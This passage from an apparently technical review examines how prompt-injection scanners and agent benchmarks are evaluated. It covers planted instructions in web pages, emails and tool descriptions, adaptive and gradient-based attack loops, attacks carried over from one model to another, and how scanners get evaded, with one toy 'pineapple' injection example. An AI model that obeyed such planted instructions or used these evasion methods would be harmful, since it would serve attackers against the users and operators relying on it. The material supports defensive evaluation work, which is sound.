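A scanner's operator may reasonably want to catch failed attempts too, because an injection that fails on one model may succeed on another. Testing for that requires a different set of target texts. The contest's data support testing with or without failed attempts. One subset holds about 29,000 distinct emails that triggered the tool. Another holds 130,000 that a language model labelled by type of attack, and a manual check of 200 labels found 198 correct. A scanner's detection rate on one subset is weak evidence of its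 rate on the other.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The simplest way to score an agent's behaviour is to check its actions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses yes-or-no checks on the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the emails it sent. The attack and the user's task have separate checks, because an agent can complete both. A check that crashes counts as "no", which can only lower the recorded attack success.

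Checks of this kind can be too strict. According to *AgentArmor* (2025), AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the simulated environment changes exactly as the attacker intended. If the goal is to forward all of a user's unread emails, the attacker must receive every one, so an agent that forwarded nine out of ten would look safe.

Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, had the opposite fault. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. Once the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Some of the attacker's tools were also harmless, so the benchmark would have penalised a defence for correctly allowing them.

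Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found AgentDojo injections that overwrote information the user's task depended on, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the injection. After they restored the missing information and relaxed some overly strict checks, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. A defence tested on the original benchmark could therefore have stopped every attack and still seemed to make the agent less useful.

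The attacker's goals also need checking. For *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections whose goals are close to the user's task, three experts reviewed 600 goals that had already passed an automatic filter. Of the supposedly harmful goals, 86.7% in language tasks and 92.0% in agent tasks met the benchmark's criteria for harm.

### Graders that make mistakes

Some outcomes, such as whether an email contains a misleading summary, are hard to check with fixed rules, so evaluators ask a language model to judge them. *Beyond Instruction Override* gives the judge only the relevant piece of text, asks it one specific question three times, and uses the majority answer. Many other evaluations give the judge a whole response or a log of everything the agent did.

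Audits have found high agreement between judges and people. The judge in *On Task, Off Track* agreed with the experts in 91% to 93% of cases, depending on the type of attack. Agreement was 96% over 100 cases in *SynChain* (2026) and 98% over 200 in *PISmith* (2026). But the last two studies each found four disagreements, and in all eight the judge had accepted an attack that people did not count as a clear success, an error that makes defences look weaker than they are.

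*PISmith* reports a false-positive rate of at most 2% for the judge, but it divides the four errors by all 200 cases when it should divide by the number of failed attacks. If half the cases were failed attacks, the rate would be 4%. *SynChain* reports no significant sign of bias (*p* = 0.125), but all four disagreements pointed the same way, and 0.125 is the lowest value its test can produce with only four disagreements.

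A small error rate matters most when real successes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 attacks work and the judge wrongly accepts 4% of the other 980, it would record 59 successes, nearly three times the true number.

An automated attacker can make grading errors much worse by learning what the grader rewards. Nasr and colleagues describe one that was supposed to make a model produce a chosen phrase despite a defence. Its score depended on how likely the model was to produce the phrase, and it found that repeating a string many times raised that likelihood. The higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. An audit of ordinary attacks would not reveal how a grader handles text optimised to score highly.

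Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. This is the best safeguard against inflated success rates, and it is practical when successes are few. But checking only the successes misses attacks that the grader wrongly marked as failures, so an evaluator also needs to read a sample of the failures. The *SynChain* audit covered cases chosen regardless of outcome and found no missed successes.

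### Faults in the underlying data

A detector can also score well by using clues unrelated to a text's wording, such as the numbered steps in RAID's machine-written recipes. Dugan and colleagues noticed that human-written abstracts had line breaks throughout that the machine versions lacked. These clues can make a detector look robust, because swapping synonyms or misspelling words leaves a numbered list intact. The three-point drop in a RoBERTa classifier's score after cleaning reflects only the clues that Dugan and colleagues found and removed. They said they couldn't yet tell whether such clues explained the high scores in the competition.

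Length may be another clue. RAID's human texts average 379 tokens and its machine texts 323, with GPT-3's averaging only 186. A detector that tends to flag short texts, as RADAR does, would benefit from the difference. Shill and Nandi avoided this in their tests of length by cutting the human texts to match the machine ones.

Layout clues can also make a detector look fragile. Shill and Nandi's RoBERTa classifier, trained on ChatGPT's answers, had an AUROC of 0.72 on unaltered RAID texts. Adding paragraph breaks to the machine texts, without changing any words, cut this to 0.39. When the human texts had the extra breaks too, it was 0.68. The classifier apparently relied heavily on layout, which became misleading when only the machine texts had extra breaks.

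DetectRL has a more serious fault in its labels. Shill and Nandi found that in one of its prepared evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text. The matching training set had 10,847 such records out of 32,574. They traced the records to DetectRL's source files and confirmed the error using character overlap.

Even a perfect detector, one that scores every machine text above every human text, would score poorly with these labels. A third of the "human" records would rank among the machine texts, so its AUROC would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.83, instead of 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, it could flag only about ten of the mislabelled records, or 3% of them. If those records resembled the other machine texts, it would catch only about 3% of those too.

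Shill and Nandi say that the fault is limited to those two sets. The F1 scores above 97 that Wu and colleagues reported for DetectRL are therefore unlikely to come from the faulty evaluation set. With equal numbers of "human" and machine records, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 86 on that set, because it would also flag the machine texts mislabelled as human. A classifier could do better only by learning to recognise the mislabelled records.

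DetectRL's look-alike character attack also has a misleading name, because it replaces some whole words as well as characters. Cleaning the characters restored detection to between 16% and 91% of its original level, generally a much poorer recovery than on RAID. Readers who relied on the name would conclude that look-alike characters are harder to undo than they are.

### The choice of generator

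The models that wrote the machine texts can affect a score more than any rewriting does. Shill and Nandi compared each detector's AUROC on unaltered RAID texts across 22 combinations of generator and sampling method. For eight of their nine detectors, the gap between the best and worst combination was larger than the loss from the most damaging alteration. These are five of the nine:

| Detector | Best generator | Worst generator | Gap | Largest loss to an alteration |
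|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | ChatGPT, 1.000 | MosaicML, 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.181 |
| Lastde | GPT-2, 0.999 | GPT-4, 0.400 | 0.599 | 0.290 |
| Log-likelihood | GPT-2, 0.978 | MosaicML, 0.334 | 0.644 | 0.238 |
| RADAR | GPT-4, 0.971 | Mistral, 0.597 | 0.374 | 0.017 |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | Mistral chat, 0.943 | MosaicML, 0.321 | 0.622 | 0.705 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the generator, because each gap is between the extremes of 22 small groups, averaging about 33 machine texts each, whereas each loss is an average over all the generators. Even so, gaps of 0.4 to 0.6 are far too large to be due to chance. The sampling method accounts for part of them, since every best score came from greedy decoding and every worst one from random sampling.

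Most of the worst scores came from base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots and which few people use to write essays. A benchmark limited to chat models would probably give higher scores and be closer to everyday use, but it would miss the texts these detectors are worst at detecting. It also wouldn't favor every detector, since Lastde did worst on GPT-4.

If a benchmark changes its generators between editions, its "robustness" scores could rise or fall by more than the effect of any rewriting. To prevent this, evaluators can report a detector's scores separately for each generator, with the score on unaltered texts next to the score on rewritten ones.

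## Benchmarks for injection scanners and agents

Injection benchmarks test either scanners or agents. A scanner benchmark runs a scanner on labelled texts and counts its errors, much as RAID does for detectors of machine-generated text. An agent benchmark gives an agent a task, plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and records whether the agent carried out the planted instruction and whether it finished the user's task.

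Suppose a user asks an agent when the local library closes, and the library's web page contains a line telling AI agents to end every reply with the word "pineapple". The scanner gives the page a low score and lets it through. The agent reports the closing time and never mentions pineapples. A scanner benchmark would record a missed injection, while an agent benchmark would record a failed attack and a completed task. Other combinations are possible:

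| Scanner | Agent | Scanner benchmark records | Agent benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the line | Ignores it | Miss | Failed attack, completed task |
| Misses the line | Adds "pineapple" | Miss | Successful attack |
| Flags the page and drops it | Never learns the closing time | Detection | Failed attack, failed task |
| Flags a clean page and drops it | Never learns the closing time | False positive | Failed task |

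Shaikh and Montaruli tested both a scanner and agents on the same 45 scenarios with poisoned tool descriptions. Their scanner rejected 20 of them, a result that doesn't depend on the agent's model. Without the scanner, the attack success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The 25 scenarios the scanner missed would therefore matter far more to a company running Nova Pro than to one running Claude Fable 5.

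### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo is the agent benchmark that most later work builds on. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, began with four simulated environments. Each has a set of tools and a state, meaning the emails, files, messages or bank balances that the tools read and change. They then wrote user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives the test cases:

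| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has grown since. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at more than 900 combinations.

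The state contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as the body of an email. An attack is a short function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps evaluators put the injection where the agent will look.

After the agent runs, one program checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

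Agent benchmarks can report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. An evaluator with several attacks can also count a test case as a successful attack if any of them works.

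Attack success rates need to be read alongside benign utility, because an agent that can't complete ordinary tasks is also unlikely to complete the attacker's. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were generally easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often tried to follow the injection and failed. That pattern no longer holds across developers. Anthropic's newest models had the lowest attack success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, although Mistral Large 3 had a higher rate than its predecessor (43.7% against 21.6%).

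The choice of goals also greatly affects the attack success rate. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal requiring two unrelated actions never succeeded. The average over all 629 cases therefore depends heavily on how many goals of each kind the benchmark contains.

### What scanner errors do to an agent

AgentDojo can also measure how a scanner's errors affect an agent's performance. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues used ProtectAI's classifier to scan the tool outputs of a GPT-4o agent, and stopped the agent whenever the classifier flagged one. The classifier raised so many false alarms that benign utility fell considerably.

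Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, measured both kinds of error alongside the agent's results. Their own defence asks a general-purpose language model to find any injected instruction and cuts it out, so the agent still gets the rest of the tool output. All figures are percentages, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Clean outputs flagged | Poisoned outputs missed | Utility under attack | Attack success |
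|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| ProtectAI classifier | 28.4 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 18.9 |
| DataSentinel | 0.1 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 38.6 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72.0 | 0.0 |

The ProtectAI classifier cut attack success by about two-thirds, but it also cut the share of completed tasks by more than half. DataSentinel, another detector, almost never flagged a clean output, yet the agent completed fewer tasks with it than with no defence. This is probably because even a correct flag can deprive the agent of information it needs. PromptArmor avoids much of this loss by removing only the injected text.

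The error rates and the attack success rates are hard to combine because Shi and colleagues averaged the error rates over four attacks, but counted an attacker's goal as met if any of the four succeeded.

PromptArmor's false-positive rate of 0.6% also depends on the clean outputs used in the test. In AgentDojo, these are invented emails, calendar entries and similar data. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn includes helpful third-party instructions that the agent may need to follow. A scanner that flags anything phrased as an instruction would wrongly flag these.

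### From a dynamic environment to a fixed test

Debenedetti and colleagues called AgentDojo "dynamic" in two senses. The agent makes several tool calls, each of which can change the environment for the next. They also wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack. They intended other researchers to add attacks designed for each new defence.

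AgentDojo came with several attacks already written. Running these takes much less work than designing a new one and lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Shi and colleagues used four of the built-in attacks for their main comparison and tested adaptive attacks separately. The four differ mainly in how they present the attacker's task to the agent, and one also uses the names of the user and the model.

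In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify AgentDojo's built-in attacks as static, meaning that the attacker writes the injection before the agent starts and never queries the target. They ran adaptive attacks in the same environments and found that defences did considerably worse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* still contrasts AgentDojo with static benchmarks, but it uses "static" to mean that the state does not change.

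Both descriptions are accurate, so a paper that reports a result "on AgentDojo" needs to specify which attacks it used. Readers can't tell from the benchmark's name whether anyone tried to get around the defence.

### PIDS-Bench and harmless look-alikes

Agent benchmarks don't separate the scanner's errors from the model's own resistance to injections. Shire and Kim published PIDS-Bench in September 2026 to test the scanner alone. Its main collection has 35,000 texts, of which slightly more than half are injections and 3,918 are for testing.

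The injections use six strategies. The most common are telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions (29%) and inventing a context that makes the attacker's request seem appropriate (24%). The others are role-play (15%), asking for protected information (13%), placing instructions in the fields of tool calls or responses (10%), and encoding the instructions (9%).

PIDS-Bench also has separate sets that test for particular weaknesses. One contains 405 injections disguised with digits in place of letters, look-alike characters or invisible characters. Another contains 1,472 harmless texts that resemble injections because they discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour, but don't try to redirect a model. Public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations supplied 872 of them, and Shire and Kim had the other 600 written for the purpose. Two people independently labelled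 a sample of 200 of the harmless texts and agreed on whether the text was harmless in all but one case.

Shire and Kim tested seven scanners. They trained the first three in the table on PIDS-Bench and took the rest as their developers released them. The threshold is 0.5 for every scanner that gives a score:

| Scanner | F1 on ordinary test texts | Disguised injections caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
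|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 98.7% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 98.8% | 47.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.966 | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 48.4% | 18.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.539 | 32.4% | 15.2% |

The DeBERTa-v3 scanner has the best F1 and flags 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts, but it flags 31% of the look-alikes from public collections. Shire and Kim warn that the 31% isn't an estimate of the false-positive rate in everyday use, because they chose the texts to provoke false alarms. If one harmless text in a hundred were a look-alike, the overall rate would rise from 1.2% to about 1.5%, though it would be far higher for a company whose staff discuss security all day.

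Moving the threshold barely helps, because most of the look-alikes that the scanner wrongly flags score near 1. In one training run, 32% of the look-alikes scored 0.9 or more and 63% scored 0.1 or less. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three of their own scanners. No scanner could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public look-alikes. DeBERTa-v3 came closest, flagging an average of 22.6% of them over five training runs.

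They then added harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms almost disappeared on the 600 purpose-written texts but remained common on the public ones, and adding more examples didn't help. A developer who wrote look-alikes for training and then tested on similar ones would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

The training set may be part of the cause. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless training text, whereas about half of the injections came from existing datasets and apparently kept their original wording. A scanner could therefore have learned to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign that a text is harmless, which would make it more likely to flag public prompts that nobody had paraphrased.

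This can't explain everything, because DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical texts and 1% of financial ones, which also came from outside collections. Vocabulary clearly matters too. A list of suspicious phrases, which Shire and Kim included for reference, caught 3.5% of the ordinary test injections but flagged 23% of the look-alikes.

The high detection rates for disguised injections are weak evidence of robustness. The training set contains the same kinds of disguise, so Shire and Kim treat the result as a test of only known alterations. The set also has no disguised harmless texts, a one-sided design that Shill and Nandi criticised in tests of machine-text detectors.

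Shire and Kim state that they assume a static attacker, and they count an attack as successful if it gets past the scanner, whether or not the injection would then work. PIDS-Bench is therefore most useful for its false-positive results, which don't depend on the attacker's skill.

### BrowseSafe++ and its paired web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a scanner can't tell them apart by topic or layout, as it might if the attacked and clean pages came from different sources.

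Most of the injections are real. Chen and colleagues found 32,187 of them on pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They left the injections unchanged and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. The other 6,488 come from an earlier version of the benchmark.

The benchmark probably makes detection look easier than it is because of how its injections were found. A classifier and a list of textual cues picked out candidate pages. Three language models then voted twice on each page, which needed at least four of the six votes to stay. Any injection subtle enough to escape these filters was therefore left out. One of the voting models, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested.

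They tested sixteen general-purpose and specialised models by asking them to classify 18,350 pages. They also trained a small scanner of their own, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the benchmark's training pairs. The table gives results for six of these on pages in HTML. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates, since half of the test pages contain an injection:

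| Model | F1 | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 11% | 1.4% |

GPT-6 Astra has a clearly higher F1 score than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 might well be better for everyday browsing, where false alarms matter more because most pages contain no injection. If false alarms were independent, an agent that opened 20 clean pages would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm with GPT-6 Astra, 56% with Opus 5.5 and 24% with BrowseSafe-Guard.

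BrowseSafe-Guard leads partly because it had trained on 29,500 pairs built in the same way as the test pairs, while the other models had only a written instruction. The prompted models' false-positive rates are far above the 0.6% that Shi and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo. The models, prompts and clean texts all differ between the two tests, and web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, that a model could mistake for injections.

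Detection also depends on the page's format. Chen and colleagues converted each page to Markdown, a plainer text format, and checked that the whole injection was still there. Detection fell by about 4 percentage points for injections that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for three less direct types, such as those that try to change the agent's preferences. A scanner tested only on HTML could therefore catch fewer injections than expected when used with an agent that reads Markdown.

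Fifteen of the models also acted as agents and attempted a user's task on the attacked pages. A model's score as a scanner is a poor predictor of its behavior as an agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had detection rates of 98% and 97% on Markdown pages, but Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues also report that, across all fifteen models, 74% of the injections a model followed were ones it had flagged in the separate test. This is partly expected, because a model that flags nearly every attacked page will have flagged nearly every injection it follows.

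### BrowseSafe-Adapt

BrowseSafe-Adapt turns the same pages into an adaptive test. It starts with the original injection and runs the agent in a sandbox. If the attack fails, language models review what the agent did and revise the injection, and the agent runs again from the same starting point. The models can change the wording, format and position of the injection, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The loop ends when a predefined check confirms that the attacker's goal was met, or after 64 attempts.

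Chen and colleagues ran it on 1,024 tasks against seven agents, none of which had a scanner in front of it. The last column covers only goals that require the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, instead of just giving a misleading answer:

| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
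| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

With the original injections, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe. After adaptation, the attack works on Kimi K2 in nearly every task and on GPT-5.5 in about two-thirds of them. The size of this gap depends partly on the limit of 64 attempts.

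Sonnet 5's 2.1% in the first column is much lower than the 19.7% of pages on which it followed an injection it had flagged. Different definitions of success probably explain much of the gap. In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's reply or tool calls followed the injection. BrowseSafe-Adapt counts an attack as successful only if the agent meets every condition of the attacker's goal.

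### Scanners of tool descriptions

Neither AgentDojo nor BrowseSafe++ tests poisoned tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) points out that benchmarks like AgentDojo plant their injections in tool outputs, which an agent reads after calling a tool, whereas it receives tool descriptions before any call. MCPTox, which is built on real MCP servers, and the benchmark in *When the Manual Lies* (2026) both test agents. In the latter, attacks succeeded more than 82% of the time against most models, and simple guardrails sometimes made things worse.

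A benchmark for injection scanners would need to include reworded versions of poisoned tool descriptions, measure the false-positive rate on ordinary tools, and test against an attacker who adapts to the scanner. Existing benchmarks usually do one or two of these.

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the largest benchmark, MCP-AttackBench, along with a scanner. The benchmark has 70,448 attacks, but 97% of them were made by combining a few dozen templates with generated instructions for getting a model to break its rules. The paper's experiments use a more varied selection of 2,153 attacks, plus 3,105 ordinary tool descriptions. Some of the attacks are obfuscated, but the set doesn't pair an attack with reworded versions of itself, so it can't be used to measure how much rewording lowers detection.

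Xing and colleagues report precision and recall but not the false-positive rate, which can be calculated if the test kept the same proportion of attacks to ordinary tools. MCP-Scan, a widely used scanner, caught 86% of the attacks and, on that assumption, flagged about 0.2% of ordinary descriptions. MCP-Shield caught 94% of the attacks but flagged about 74% of ordinary descriptions, so it would reject most of the tools users tried to install.

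The same calculation casts doubt on the last stage of their design, which asks a language model for a verdict. They say this stage reduces false positives, but with GPT-4o-mini in that role, the false-positive rate rose from about 2.7% to 6.4%, while detection rose from 94.0% to 99.5%.

In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) used reworded descriptions, but for training. They translated each description into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean and back, enlarging the training set from about 1,000 descriptions to nearly 4,000. Several of their classifiers then scored an F1 of 100%, meaning they produced no false positives or false negatives on the test set.

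That result is less impressive than it looks. The poisoned descriptions all came from MCPTox and the ordinary ones from public code repositories, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the source rather than the poisoning. The collection has only 1,440 distinct descriptions, and probably no more than about 300 ordinary ones were left for testing. By the rule of three, the actual false-positive rate could still plausibly be 1%.

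Rewording seems to defeat scanners that match fixed patterns. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner on 1,907 agent sessions, using only its built-in text patterns. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, which is no better than chance. It missed some attacks because the injections were paraphrased, and others because the malicious servers had changes only in their code, which a description scanner can't detect. The 16.3% isn't quite a false-positive rate for ordinary tools, because the sessions counted as harmless apparently include some in which a malicious server was present but did nothing.

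Shaikh and Montaruli's 25 missed scenarios are a similar mixture. In some, the injection was outside the description. In others, it was in the description but phrased as a policy or written in another language, and only these misses are evidence about the effect of wording. Their check for encoded content caught nothing because the attacks used an encoding it didn't look for.

Two attack studies go beyond fixed scenarios. *MCP-ITP* (2026) generates poisoned descriptions automatically and measures how often scanners flag them, but false-positive rate is not one of its main measures. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), each of four scanners, including the one by Xing and colleagues, caught at most 6.4% of descriptions optimised to deceive agents, while one scanner flagged every ordinary tool.

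| Source | Reworded descriptions in the test | False-positive rate on ordinary tools | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Some obfuscated, none paired with an original | Only by calculation | No |
| Mattsson and colleagues | In training only | Only as part of F1 | No |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Varied phrasing, not paired | Yes, 7.2% | No |
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Yes | By session, 16.3% | No |
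| *MCP-ITP* | Yes | Not a main measure | Automated search |
| *Spoofing the Toolbox* | Yes | Yes, for at least one scanner | To agents |

None of them clearly meets all three conditions. The studies with the strongest attackers include the least information about false alarms, and those that measure false alarms properly use fixed attacks.

Benchmarks for related scanners also don't test evasion. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), for example, tests scanners of agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. It finds that scanners with few false alarms can miss most malicious skills.

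False alarms can also inflate detection rates. *MalTool* (2026) tested scanners on real tools to which the researchers had added malicious code. Several scanners flagged many of the original tools, so they were likely to flag the malicious versions even if they missed the added code. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the harmless set to check that none were actually malicious. A benchmark of poisoned descriptions could avoid inflated detection rates by including each tool's original description, as BrowseSafe++ does with web pages, and counting a detection only when the scanner flags the poisoned version and passes the original.

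## Specifying the attacker's budget

Calling a model or a detector robust means little without describing the attacker it faced, because a company could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested seven models against injections that a group of AI agents wrote and kept revising. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when a weaker Gemini model ran the attack with 150 queries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack on itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at the maximum of 320.

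An attacker's budget is everything an evaluation lets the attacker use: knowledge, feedback, queries, final attempts, compute, money, human effort and edits to the text.

### Knowledge and feedback

The attacker's knowledge is what it knows before the first query, including which detector is in use, how it works, where its threshold is and whether anyone can download a copy. For an injection, it also includes the user's task and the rest of the page. RAID's attacker knows none of this. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system's design, as is usual in computer security.

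An attacker can also learn from a different system. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public contest in which people attacked 13 models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Denying an attacker access to the target is therefore a weaker restriction than it seems, because they can practise on a more robust model.

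Past successes count as knowledge too. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker a library of approaches that had worked on an older Gemini model, and then varied the library. These are the shares of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries:

| Attacker's library | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Empty throughout | 91% | 35% |
| Prepared in advance, then frozen | 73% | 34% |
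| Empty at first, updated after each success | 61% | 5% |

The prepared library helped the weaker attacker and made almost no difference to the stronger one. Letting the library grow during the test helped both, and the stronger attacker then won in 95% of scenarios. By the last scenario, that attacker had learned from the previous 99, so "150 queries per scenario" greatly understates its experience. Evaluators should state whether the attacker carries lessons from one test case to the next.

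Feedback is what the attacker learns from each query. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and RAID's attacker adds a level below them:

| Feedback | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | RAID |
| Verdict | Whether the detector flagged the text or the agent obeyed it | An essay checker that answers only yes or no |
| Score | How suspicious the text looked | Biswas's automated rewriter |
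| Full internal access | The model's weights, internal states and gradients | A scanner that the attacker has downloaded |

A detector's score is more useful to an attacker than its verdict. If a rewrite lowers a text's score from 0.99 to 0.93 and the threshold is 0.9, the verdict doesn't change, but the attacker can see from the score that the rewrite helped. Gradients are more useful still, because they indicate which changes to the input would lower the score.

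Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can give an attacker more information than a verdict alone. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether seeing this reasoning helps the attacker. With Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance at 150 queries fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker could read its reasoning, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 73% to 61%. Two older models lost only two percentage points each, which could be chance with 100 scenarios.

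### Preparation and final attempts

A query is any use of a system to learn how it responds. A final attempt is the submission of a text to the real target, where success does harm and failure may alert someone. A student who runs thirty drafts through a detector at home and hands in one essay has made thirty queries and one final attempt, and the teacher sees only the final attempt.

An attack's total number of queries can be far larger than the number sent to the target. Nasr and colleagues cite GCG, a 2023 method that uses a model's gradients to optimise a string of 20 tokens. It takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Because GCG needs gradients, these queries run on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, and the target's operator sees none of them.

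Kurakin and colleagues counted a scenario as broken as soon as one of the 320 queries succeeded, so their 66% success rate could describe two different attackers. One has private access to the same model, searches there, and sends the victim only the text that worked. The other sends up to 320 suspicious texts to the victim's agent, which gives the operator many chances to notice. The private attacker is at a slight disadvantage because a model's output varies between runs, so a text that worked once may fail the next time. Rerunning each successful text several times would show how often this happens.

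CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment that separated attack development from testing. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. These rates are only of historical interest, because the target was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later Claude models resist far better. The design is still good, because the attackers could not tune an attack to the tasks used to measure its success.

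An attacker can also spread final attempts over many victims, so a first-attempt success rate low enough to reassure a single user may still be high enough for the attacker. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (a report on the models' tests and safeguards) that one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it. If a thousand agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying the email, the attacker can expect two successes without trying anyone twice.

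### Edits, computing and people

The budget needs a limit on edits, because without one an attacker could replace a machine-written essay with a human-written one and evade every detector. The limit can be a share of the text, such as the quarter of words changed in the test of OpenAI's watermark detector. It can also be a location, as with Kurakin and colleagues' attacker, who could add text at one marked place in a tool's output and change nothing else.

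Computing and money cover the queries themselves and the system that writes the attacks. The second part matters more than most evaluations acknowledge. The next table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted 150 queries, by the model that ran the attack:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
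|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted each of the three weaker attackers about three-quarters of the time, but it resisted the strongest attacker a third of the time with the same number of queries. A query count therefore defines a budget only when paired with the name of the attacking model. It also goes out of date, because next year's attacker will achieve more with 150 queries.

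The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts against a system guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.05%, but only for similar attempts.

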